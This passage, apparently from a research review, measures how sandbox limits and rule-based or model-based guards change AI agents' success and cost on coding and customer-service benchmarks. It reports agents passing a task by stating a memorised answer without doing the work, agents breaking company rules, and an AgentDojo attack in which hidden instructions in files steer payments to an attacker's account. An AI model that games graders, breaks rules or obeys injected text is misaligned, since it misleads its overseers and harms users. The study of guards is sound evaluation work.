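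The drop can be even steeper on a physical robot. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a fixed policy succeeded in 19 of 20 undisturbed runs but only 21 of 100 disturbed ones. Adding a procedure that realigns the policy after a disturbance raised the latter to 90 of 100 without retraining. These disturbances didn't come from a safety filter, so the numbers may not apply to filter interventions. An operator can run a closer test by moving the arm to positions where the filter would leave it and counting how often the policy finishes the task from there.

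## Coding agents in locked-down computers: restrictions tightened in steps

A coding agent is a language model that works on a computer by typing commands. When a restriction blocks one action, the agent usually has alternatives, whereas a robot arm stopped by a filter may have no other way to reach a drawer. For example, an agent that can't install a program in the usual place may build its own copy somewhere else. A restriction can therefore make a task slower and more expensive even when the agent still finishes it. Coding benchmarks also come with a written solution for each task, which an operator can rerun under the restriction before running any agent.

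*Permission Denied*, by four researchers at the company Accomplish AI, measures how much restrictions reduce agents' success and increase their cost. Their tool, Boundary-Bench, runs the existing benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 on computers with progressively tighter restrictions. Its tasks include compiling a program, repairing a code repository and training a small model. In *Terminal-Bench*, Merrill, Shaw and colleagues gave each of the 89 tasks its own environment, a human-written reference solution and tests that grade the result.

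### Three levels of restriction

The policy here is a model together with its harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. The study tested 12 such combinations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build. Each attempted every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 9,612 runs:

- *Open.* The agent has administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write anywhere.
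- *No administrator rights.* The agent works as an ordinary user, with the network and file settings unchanged.
- *Strictest.* The agent also can't reach any internet domain outside a list of 205 (plus its own provider's), can write only to its workspace and a few temporary or cache folders, and has no way to regain administrator rights.

Each level keeps the restrictions of the one before, so a solution that works at the strictest level also works at the other two.

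Nobody tells the agents about the limits. The operating system enforces them, and the replacement rule is to return an ordinary error message, such as "permission denied" or a web server's 403 code, when a command is blocked. The agent learns that its command failed, but it can't easily tell a deliberate ban from a fault that might go away.

*LEANGUARD* found that tool-using agents recovered from 9.1% of denials when they were told why a call was denied, compared with 5.5% when they got a bare denial. Task success was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance ($p=0.13$). An operator who describes the limits in the agent's instructions may therefore lose somewhat less task performance than the Boundary-Bench results suggest.

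### Success and cost

At the strictest level, all 12 combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The table shows six of them. The last two columns leave out seven tasks that the researchers judged impossible at that level.

| Model | Success, open | Success, strictest | Change, points | Change in cost | Change in success without the seven, points | Change in cost without the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
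| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | +167% | −2.4 | +68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 | +29% | −3.2 | +24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | −11.2 | +19% | −4.0 | +11% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 | +47% | −12.2 | +20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 | +16% | −12.2 | +9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 | +21% | −13.5 | +20% |

Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points, and cost rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest increase in cost.

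Grok's cost for one attempt at all 89 tasks rose from \$46.20 at the open level to \$123.49 at the strictest. Most of the increase came from the seven impossible tasks, whose cost rose from \$1.28 to \$47.85. An operator who knew these tasks were impossible could save that money by not assigning them.

To compare the two kinds of loss, the operator has to assign a value of $v$ dollars to each completed task. The return from one attempt at the benchmark is then $v$ times the number of completed tasks, minus the cost. Grok's loss is $6.3v+77.29$ dollars and Luna's is $16.0v+2.13$ dollars, so Grok loses more from the restriction if a task is worth less than about \$7.75, and Luna loses more if it is worth more than that.

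A restriction's effect depends on the harness as well as the model. The restriction reduced Grok 4.5's success by 7.1 points in Grok Build and 13.9 points in Codex, while its cost rose by 167% in Grok Build and 98% in Codex. An operator therefore has to test the combination of model and harness it will use. The model can also vary within a run. Anthropic's safety system passed 29.9% of Claude Fable 5's requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable's results come from a mixture of the two.

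Most of the drop in the success rate came with the first step. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the rate was 73.7% at the open level, 61.4% without administrator rights and 59.4% at the strictest level.

### Checking which tasks are still possible

A lower success rate can mean that agents are coping badly or that the restriction has made some tasks impossible. To distinguish the two, the researchers audited every task at the strictest level:

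1. They reran the benchmark's reference solution with the restrictions on. It still passed for 50 tasks.
2. For the other 39, they tried to write a new solution that obeyed the restrictions. They succeeded for 32.
3. They examined the remaining seven and concluded that no permitted solution exists.
4. They looked for failed runs in which the agent had in fact reached the goal, and corrected five grading scripts that were too narrow. Five of the 32 new solutions pass only with these corrections.

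The 50 old solutions and 32 new ones are solvability witnesses, so 82 of the 89 tasks have one.

Some of the new solutions were easy to write. The reference solutions for two DNA-design tasks begin by installing software that only prints diagnostics, so the researchers left out that step. Others took ingenuity. One task requires a code server that a named user can log in to. Normally an administrator would have to create that user's account, so the researchers wrote a small login server that accepts the right name and password without an account.

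Six of the seven impossible tasks require the agent to put files in a protected system folder. The seventh asks for the number of tokens, or units of text, in a dataset that is available only from a site not on the approved list.

A witness is reliable only if the script that accepts it checks for all the required work. The researchers replaced their first witness for a document-processing task because it skipped a required step, reading the scanned text.

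### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Each level had 3,204 runs. Based on the published rates, 2,360 runs succeeded at the open level and 1,903 at the strictest, a drop of 457.

| Source of the loss | Successful runs lost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks judged impossible | 203 | 44% |
| Correct work that the original grading scripts rejected | 36 | 8% |
| Other failures on the 82 possible tasks | 218 | 48% |

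If the audit is right, no policy can avoid the first loss. The second is a measurement error. The third is a drop from 72.5% to 65.1% on tasks that some policy could still complete.

The formal split into unavoidable and adaptation loss gives different figures. On the 82 possible tasks the restricted optimum is 100%, because a policy could in principle carry out every witness. The unavoidable loss is therefore $72.5-100=-27.5$ points and the adaptation loss is $100-65.1=34.9$ points. The restriction accounts for 7.4 points of the adaptation loss, since the agents already fell 27.5 points short of perfect success at the open level.

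Retraining or better instructions might not recover all of those 7.4 points. A witness proves that a solution exists, but not that it is the best one or that an agent of similar ability would find it. The researchers wrote the witnesses knowing the exact restrictions, and the permitted route can be much harder than the original.

Witnesses are even less useful for splitting the increase in cost. A policy that already knew the solution could type it in at almost no cost, so the lowest possible cost is close to zero with or without the restriction. It would be more useful to compare with the same agents after telling them the limits, or with agents trained under those limits, because their success and cost would show how much of the loss is recoverable in practice.

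### A forecast before any agent runs

The first step of the audit needs no agent. The operator runs 89 scripts and notes which ones fail. *Permission Denied* shows that this simple test predicts where the losses will be:

| Possible tasks | Success, open | Success, strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution fails (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% |
| Reference solution still works (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% |

The two groups were about equally difficult at the open level, but the first group lost 15.8 points and the second lost 2.0, a drop that could be due to chance. The 32 tasks in the first group account for 83.5% of the added failures on possible tasks.

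The test identifies the tasks at risk but not how much success they will lose. Combined with the agents' old success rates, it can give a range for the overall drop. The agents had completed the seven tasks that became impossible in 87.7% of open runs, so losing all of those successes would reduce overall success by 6.9 points. If the 32 tasks at risk also lost all their successes, the drop would be 32.2 points. The actual drop was 14.3 points. The range assumes that the other 50 tasks lose nothing, which was nearly true here.

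The restrictions affected success rates very differently across tasks in the at-risk group. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two of these tasks 100 times at both the open and strictest levels. Success stayed at about 84% on building a C compiler but fell from 90% to 29% on a task that involved training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both. In 97% of the restricted runs, the added cost came from building a workaround, such as compiling tools from source or finding substitute data.

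Whether a task's reference solution fails also predicts how much its cost will rise. For each combination and task, the researchers divided the average cost at the strictest level by the average cost at the open level. The mean of these ratios was 2.59 for tasks whose reference solution fails and 1.14 for the rest. These figures overstate the effect on a budget because a rise from one cent to five counts as much as a rise from one dollar to five. Over all 82 possible tasks, the mean ratio is about 1.7, but the total bill rose by only 23%.

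An operator without reference solutions may be able to use logs of successful runs instead. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that three models had completed and identified the tools used in every successful run. They then removed those tools and predicted that the task would become impossible. Human reviewers confirmed this for 268 of 283 sampled tasks. The method needs a short, fixed list of tools with few substitutes. A coding agent with a command line can often write a substitute itself, so the same prediction would probably be wrong more often.

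### Timeouts, wrong answers and giving up

The agents rarely responded to the restrictions by stopping early. On the 82 possible tasks, with the corrected grading scripts, the runs ended as follows:

| Level | Completed | Ran out of time | Finished with a wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
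| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Most of the added timeouts came from open-weight models such as Kimi K3, all of which ran in a harness called Terminus-2. In the combinations that used Codex, almost all the added failures were wrong solutions.

The study counts a failed run as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on that task. It would count an agent that gave up after an hour as having produced a wrong solution. The table therefore shows that agents seldom quit quickly, but not how often they give up after longer attempts.

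Persistence helps an agent only when the task is possible. Cheng and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether each task was possible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. The models attempted 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks. When they did so and failed, they used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as when they stopped. Having one model plan and another carry out the plan reduced the share attempted to between 2.6% and 19.6%.

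Because so many of the added failures are timeouts, the deadline partly determines whether a restriction lowers the success rate or raises the cost. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deadlines in *Benchmarks as Software*, without adding any restriction. More than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts. With the standard deadlines, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but most of this gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long.

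With longer deadlines, the restricted agents would probably complete more tasks and also spend more. The newer version 4.0 of the benchmark gives every task eight hours, and Terminal-Bench reports that the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Repeating the experiment on that version would show how much of the drop in success came from a lack of time.

Restricted runs that succeed also take longer. *Permission Denied* compared successful runs by the same combination on the same task. At the strictest level, successful runs took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens. On tasks whose reference solution fails, the increases were 36% and 70%. The figures exclude tasks that a combination could no longer complete, so they probably understate the extra work.

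### Why blocked actions don't measure the loss

The researchers also counted blocked actions in the 2,051 runs at the strictest level that had complete logs. A third of these runs had at least one blocked action. The share was 14% on tasks whose reference solution still worked, 52% on tasks that needed a new solution and 68% on the impossible tasks.

On the tasks that needed a new solution, runs without a blocked action succeeded 66.2% of the time and runs with one succeeded 46.7% of the time. Harder tasks may lead to more blocks and to more failures whatever the agent does, so this 19.5-point difference does not measure how much hitting a block lowers success.

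The comparison can also miss effects of the restriction. An agent that notices it lacks administrator rights may go straight to a workaround, so its log contains no blocked action even though the restriction changed its behavior.

The counts of blocked actions are unreliable too. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still works, successful runs averaged 1.04 blocked actions, compared with 0.67 for failed runs. About 62% of the blocked network requests were repeated attempts to reach the same destination, and some were automatic retries by an installer. The logs are also unevenly incomplete because the researchers excluded transcripts too long to store in full. Only 213 of Grok 4.5's 801 runs across the three levels had complete logs.

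Comparing success rates at the open and strictest levels avoids these problems, because the researchers assigned the restriction to every task and combination. As with the vehicles, the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much each one reduces task performance.

### When the grading script rejects a workaround

One task asks the agent to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. An ordinary user can build the program in the workspace and add that folder to the list of places where the computer looks for commands. The grading script checked only the administrator's list, so all 36 runs at the strictest level failed. After the researchers changed the script to check the workspace as well, 29 of the 36 runs (80.6%) passed. The success rate at the open level was 97.2%, so the restriction lowered the success rate by about 17 points, rather than the 97 points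 implied by the original grading.

They corrected four other scripts in the same way. A correction could let a script look in an additional place but could not remove a check, and the corrected script ran at all three restriction levels. Success rose from zero to 19.4% on a task that involves writing a statistical sampler and did not change on the other three tasks. Together, the corrections changed 36 runs from failures to successes, raising success on the 82 possible tasks from 63.9% to 65.1%.

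One of the remaining failures is debatable. Agents had to install a statistics package and use it to estimate some quantities. The estimates were correct in 34 of 36 restricted runs, but every run failed because no agent had set up the package so that other programs could find it. The researchers treat these as real failures. An operator who wanted only the estimates would count those 34 runs as successes, which would reduce the loss on the possible tasks by about another point.

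Grading scripts make such mistakes without restrictions too. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1 was released because 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 needed repairs. Buchanan and colleagues found a mismatch between instructions and tests in 57% of those 28 tasks. On five tasks, success rose from at most 15% to more than 50% after repairs that focused on the grading scripts. A restriction makes the problem worse because it pushes agents towards solutions that the script's author never considered. The errors then occur mostly in the restricted runs, so they don't cancel out when the operator compares the two levels.

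Boundary-Bench does its grading outside the restricted environment. If the restriction also applied to the grading script, valid work could fail because a test couldn't download a file it needed. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to measure this by regrading solutions that had already passed, this time with the network off.

Scripts can also pass an agent that hasn't done the work. At the strictest level, agents passed the token-counting task in 13 runs by submitting the right number, 79586, although they couldn't reach the data. They may have memorised the answer in training. Cheng and colleagues also examined 100 apparent successes on impossible tasks and found that in 91, the model had stated the answer without using any of the required tools.

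Passes on supposedly impossible tasks are therefore worth investigating. The published rates imply that Grok 4.5 passed five runs on the seven impossible tasks at the strictest level. It attempted the token-counting task only three times, so at least two of these passes were on other tasks. Either the audit missed a permitted solution or another script has a gap. If a permitted solution exists, part of the loss the audit treats as unavoidable could be avoided.

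### Three trials, one benchmark

Three trials are too few to judge a single task. If the true success rate falls from 90% to 29%, as on the image-classifier task, three trials at each level will show no drop about one time in twelve. Averages over 89 tasks are much steadier, but they still vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on another coding benchmark could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

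*Permission Denied* gives no intervals for the change in each combination's success rate, but they can be estimated roughly from the published spread between repetitions. The 95% interval is about 4 to 11 points for Grok 4.5's drop of 7.1 points, and about 13 to 24 points for Claude Sonnet 5's drop of 18.3 points. The difference between these two drops is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but Grok's drop of 2.4 points on the 82 possible tasks could be. The intervals cover only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, so a different set of tasks could give quite different losses.

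The benchmark is also unlike most everyday programming. Many of its tasks involve installing unusual software or setting up servers, which these restrictions make difficult. An agent that mostly edits existing code might lose much less performance. It is also unknown how much newer models would lose. The best unrestricted score in the study was 83.9%, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September 2026.

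Limits on memory and processing power may add to the loss. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), one Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without these limits than with the benchmark's limits strictly enforced. Building the C compiler was one of the tasks that improved most with extra memory. Terminal-Bench's maintainers based some of the limits on what the reference solution needs, but a workaround that compiles everything from source may need more. Some agents in Boundary-Bench may therefore have failed because they ran out of memory while building a permitted solution.

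The strictest level changes the network, files and privileges together, so the agents' results can't show how much each restriction reduces success. The order of the steps also affects the results. The step to the strictest level reduced average success by only 2 points, but network limits could have a larger effect on their own, because some of the tasks they would have disrupted were already failing without administrator rights.

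Of the 32 reference solutions that the researchers had to replace, 15 failed only because of file or privilege limits, six only because of network limits and 11 because of both. These counts are only a rough guide to how much each restriction lowers the agents' performance. Measuring that would require runs that change one restriction at a time. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for permissions that a project's instructions call for a coding agent to have. It runs the task with and without a permission and reports the ones the agent did not need.

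## Customer-service agents: which rule causes which failure

Customer-service agents are language models that talk to customers and call tools, which are functions that look up or change company records. Losses in task performance are easier to trace to a single rule in these agents, because their restrictions are usually written as separate rules and a log can record which rule blocked each call.

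Researchers often test customer-service agents on τ-bench, which simulates an airline and a retailer, or on its successor τ²-bench, which adds a telecom company. In each task, another language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written rules, for example about which tickets it may cancel. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state.

### How a block can raise success

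Several of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. If an agent cancels a ticket against the written rules, the tool still reports success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of failures by a small model, GPT-4o mini, left the database in the wrong state without a tool error. They then added four rules, each of which checks a proposed change against the database and either allows it or blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. The model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials (five on each of 50 tasks). A repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

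The restriction raises success because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in a state that counts as a failure. Blocking the change gives the agent another chance to finish correctly. In one task, where the customer lies to get a cancellation, agents with the rules succeeded in all 16 trials, while agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16. But blocking a change doesn't always help. In another task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly triggered the same rule and failed all five trials.

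Some of the gain from adding rules can come from tasks where the agent should change nothing. *NOMOS* tested automatically compiled airline rules on Llama 3.3 70B, whose success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the rules on, 117 of 250 trials succeeded, but the agent made only 28 calls that could change the database across all the trials. At least 89 of the successful trials therefore left the records as they were. An operator whose customers mostly need changes would probably see a smaller gain, or a loss.

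The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. Reddy and colleagues' rules raised success by 30 points on eight tasks selected for frequent violations, compared with 12.4 points on all 50. Many of the retailer's tools already return an error when a call doesn't meet the company's conditions, which leaves few violations for extra rules to prevent. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the rules, which could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a programming error that blocked corrected calls.

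### Comparing tasks by whether a rule fired

If blocks cause the gain, it should appear in tasks where a rule blocks something. For GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, Reddy and colleagues divided the airline tasks by whether any rule fired, meaning it blocked a call in at least one restricted trial.

| Model | Group | Tasks | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
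| GPT-4o mini | A rule fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | No rule fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | A rule fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | No rule fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The pattern suggests that the blocks help but doesn't prove it, because the groups depend on what the agent did in the same restricted trials that supply the success rates.

A constructed example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the rules only record violations and block nothing, so their true effect is zero. On every task, the agent breaks a rule in 10% of trials and fails exactly those trials. With five monitored trials per task, 59% of tasks will show no violation by chance. These tasks seem to have gained 10 points, because all their monitored trials succeeded, compared with 90% of their unmonitored trials. The remaining tasks seem to have lost 14 points.

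In this example, the bias makes the rules look worse on the tasks where they fire, so it would hide a gain like GPT-5.2's instead of creating one. The bias can also make the rules look better. If an agent has to get far into a task before it can break a rule, the tasks where a rule fired will tend to be those where the restricted trials were going well.

The GPT-5.2 results also come from only five trials per task, without a repeat. The model's overall gain of 10.4 points has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 20.8, and Reddy and colleagues give no intervals for its two groups.

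An operator can avoid the bias by using a shadow run on one batch of unrestricted trials to sort tasks into groups, then comparing fresh trials with and without the rules in each group. This would show whether the rules help or hurt in a group of tasks, but not which rule is responsible.

### Removing one rule at a time

Reddy and colleagues assessed individual rules by removing each in turn from a set of five (the original four plus one on basic-economy tickets). They also checked every blocked call against the task's reference solution and counted a block as wrong if the solution includes that call.

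| Rule | Calls blocked | Blocked wrongly | Change in success after removal, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible tickets | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 | +3 |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 40 | +3 |
| Basic-economy limits | 18 | 3 | +6 |
| Keep the number of passengers | 9 | 0 | +4 |

The baggage rule blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were correct. Removing the rule raised success by three points, which seems to confirm that it was hurting performance.

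That increase is weak evidence, however. Success also rose by four points when the passenger rule was removed, although that rule had blocked only nine calls, all of them correctly. If each version ran for 250 trials, four points is ten trials, and nine blocked calls could have affected at most nine. Chance must therefore account for some of that increase, and it could account for all of the increase seen without the baggage rule. For the original four rules together, the interval from 250 trials ran from 4.0 to 21.2 points, so a test of this size can't reliably detect a three-point effect.

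If the rules acted independently, the removal effects in the last column would imply that all five together lower success by 14 points, but the original four raised it by 12. Chance may explain much of this difference, but rules can also overlap. When two rules would block the same call, the log records only the first, and removing either one changes little because the other still blocks the call. Testing each rule alone, as well as removing it from the full set, would help reveal such overlaps.

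The check against reference solutions is therefore the better reason to repair the baggage rule. This check also has limits, because a task may have more than one correct solution and a call can be correct but premature. Some of the 20 calls that the reading rule wrongly blocked may have needed only a lookup first.

### Finding a faulty rule before it goes live

An operator can look for faulty rules in advance by replaying calls that ought to pass. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the reference solutions of its retail benchmark. Of the 116 calls, 27 reached one of its fixed rules, and the rules blocked none of them. A rule that behaved like the airline's baggage rule would probably have failed this test.

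*NOMOS* replays recorded conversations in which the unrestricted agent succeeded. In the telecom conversations, one compiled rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. The written rules require the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade requests while a bill was overdue.

The same rule applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it was a sensible precaution and blocked none of 44 tool calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed that protection. An operator should therefore count blocks separately for each combination of rule and tool.

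### Auditing blocked calls in harmless conversations

A live agent may take a different route from the reference solution, so replay can miss wrong blocks. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also examined what two guards blocked while agents served customers with legitimate requests. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each handled 207 such conversations per guard. One guard used fixed rules to check proposed changes against the database. The other used a language model to read the conversation and judge the change.

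| Harmless conversations | Fixed rules | Language model as checker |
|---|---|---|
| Success (92.7% without a guard) | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Conversations with a block | 32 | 307 |
| Blocked calls that the task did not authorise | 32 | 52 |
| Authorised calls blocked at first, allowed later | 0 | 175 |
| Authorised calls never allowed | 0 | 147 |

The fixed rules blocked only unauthorised calls, and success rose by three points. Without a guard, some models had used forbidden tools even for customers with legitimate requests.

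The language model blocked 322 authorised calls, but 175 of them went through after a missing step, such as asking the customer to confirm. The other 147 never went through. They occurred in 101 conversations, and 100 of those conversations failed.

In one of these conversations, the store had already approved a refund and recorded its approval. The agent confirmed the details with the customer and tried three times to issue the refund. Each time, the checker blocked the refund for lack of proof that the store had completed a claim review, although the recorded approval was that proof. The agent then handed the customer to a human, which counts as a failure.

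Even the 100 failures don't measure the checker's effect exactly, because total failures rose by only 83, from 91 without a guard to 174 with the checker. Some of the 100 conversations would have failed anyway, or the checker prevented failures in other conversations.

The audit can also help trace wrong blocks to part of the checker's instructions, which included a checklist of conditions for each tool. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues removed the checklist for Claude Opus 4.8, the share of harmless conversations with a block fell from 15.5% to 4.8%. The number of these conversations in which an authorised call never went through fell from 17 to 9, though that drop could be due to chance.

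### Changing the refusal message

Reddy and colleagues' rules always gave a reason for a block, so part of the gain could come from the explanation rather than the block itself. *LEANGUARD* separated the two effects by running five Qwen models on τ²-bench without rules, with bare refusals, and with refusals that name the violated rule and add a hint.

| Model size, parameters | No rules | Bare refusal | Explained refusal |
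|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| 2 billion | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 4 billion | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| 9 billion | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| 27 billion | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Across all models, the drop with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.007$), while the smaller drop with explanations could be ($p=0.21$). This doesn't establish that explanations help because, as noted earlier, the difference between the two kinds of refusal could also be due to chance.

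The results for individual models are even less certain. Each model attempted 278 tasks once per version. If we treat the versions as independent samples, differences of seven or eight points can arise by chance, and no difference between versions in the table is larger than that.

Explanations can't be the main reason the largest model seems to do worse when refusals include them. The model solved 43 tasks when refusals were bare but failed them when refusals came with explanations. In 35 of those failures, it never received a refusal, so it never saw an explanation.

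*LEANGUARD* also replayed the conversations without rules to find calls that the rules would have blocked. At least 33 forbidden calls changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. If the replay missed few such conversations, a guard that blocked only these calls could have changed the success rate by at most about two points. Bare refusals lowered it by 3.8 points, so some of the drop probably came from chance or from blocking other calls, including lookups and calls that would have failed anyway.

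Part of the drop may also come from how the researchers translated the company's rules. Two of the translated rules were stricter than the written ones and accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls. Comparing the translated rules with the written ones would let an operator remove such losses without giving up any protection the company asked for.

Another possible replacement rule is to correct the blocked call automatically. *LEANGUARD* searched for small edits that would make a denied call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 1,613 denied calls, so automatic correction could help with only about one denial in 18. The effect on success is unknown because the search ran after the conversations had ended.

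### Rules that make a task impossible

Better messages can't help if the task requires an action that the restriction always blocks. In a second experiment, *LEANGUARD* used DTap, a benchmark that includes both attacks on agents and harmless tasks. When agents were allowed to read a customer's records but not change anything, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Under the restriction, success on telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, stayed at about 75%. In travel, finance and law, tasks that required changes failed. The restriction lowered the five models' overall success rates from a range of 20% to 75% to a narrower range of 10% to 18%. We would expect this if the restriction had made most of the tasks impossible, in which case retraining the agents would recover little of the loss.

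A rule can also make a task impossible by blocking legitimate requests along with attacks. *NOMOS* tested its rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the files and messages that an agent reads. One banking rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. It blocks payments to an attacker's account number hidden in a file, but it also blocks a bill payment that the user requested if the correct account number appears only in a file.

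The loss in task performance depends on how many legitimate tasks use information of this kind. In the banking tasks, the success rate without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elsewhere in AgentDojo, *NOMOS* reports losses of up to 76 points.

*NOMOS* isolates the effect of one rule in workplace chat. The rule never fired at first because it checked an input called "recipient", which the chat tools don't have. After *NOMOS* changed it to check any target that the user hadn't named, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 trials to none, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

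The losses in customer service may be smaller than these, because each AgentDojo task gives the agent a single instruction and no one to answer its questions. A deployed agent could show the customer the account number and ask for confirmation. Allowing payment after confirmation would be a different rule with its own risks, but it could make the legitimate payment possible again.

### Succeeding every time

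τ-bench measures consistency with pass^$k$, which, like all-pass@$k$, requires an agent to succeed in all $k$ trials of a task. The score is an average over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With four successes in five trials, the estimate for $k=2$ is $6/10=60\%$. Squaring the success rate of 80% would give 64%, which is too high on average because it includes pairs that count the same trial twice. When $k=n$, pass^$k$ is the share of tasks on which the agent never failed.

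| Test | $k$ | Average success, no rules | Average success, rules | pass^$k$, no rules | pass^$k$, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Reddy and colleagues | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Airline, *NOMOS* | 5 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Retail, *NOMOS* | 4 | 52.4% | 50.2% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

In Reddy and colleagues' test, the number of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed successfully in every trial rose from 4 to 13 out of 50. A fixed rule blocks the same forbidden change in every trial, so it can prevent a mistake that the agent makes only some of the time. Reliability therefore improved more than average success did.

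*NOMOS*, which used the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 for the tests in the table, shows why an operator should report several values of $k$. On the airline tasks, average success rose by 8.4 points (interval −1.2 to 18.0), while success at $k=2$ rose by 13.2 points (interval 2.6 to 24.0). At $k=5$ the interval again included zero, because the estimate then depends on the few tasks with no failures.

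### Blocked calls and safe success

In the retail tasks, *NOMOS* found that adding the rules changed the overall success rate little, but safe success (success with no rule violation) rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Without the rules, 52 of the 239 successful conversations included a violation, mostly because the agent made a second change after the customer had said yes only once.

The written rules can be read as either allowing or forbidding an agent to make several announced changes after one yes from the customer. If they allow it, safe success was already 47.1% without the rules, and nearly all of the gain disappears. An operator should settle such questions before comparing success rates, because the answers can determine whether a restriction appears to help.

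An agent may complete few tasks safely even when a checker blocks most of its violations. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on τ-bench, with and without a language model that checked each proposed action. In the retail tasks, the checker caught 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant calls. With the company's rules in the checker's instructions, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of these tasks, but only 0.6% without a violation. Across both models and both τ-bench domains, the share of tasks completed without a violation never exceeded 5.3%.

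One reason is that a single missed violation makes the whole conversation unsafe. The 94% probably also leaves out many violations. A separate audit found invented identifiers, such as a made-up customer name, in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations, but in the version with the company's rules, the checker rejected a call in at most 157 of 345 conversations (45.5%).

Sah and colleagues also found that, with every action checked, the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Most of the increase came from adding a planning step and a general checker, rather than from enforcing the company's rules. For GPT-OSS-20B in the airline tasks, these two additions raised the average from 32,500 to 86,300 tokens, and giving the checker the company's rules raised it only to 90,100.

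The fixed rules that Reddy and colleagues used require no extra model calls, but an agent may use more tokens when it retries a blocked action. To measure the effect of the blocks themselves, an operator can run the same planner and checker with and without enforcement. Both versions include planning and checking, so any difference between them should come from the blocks.
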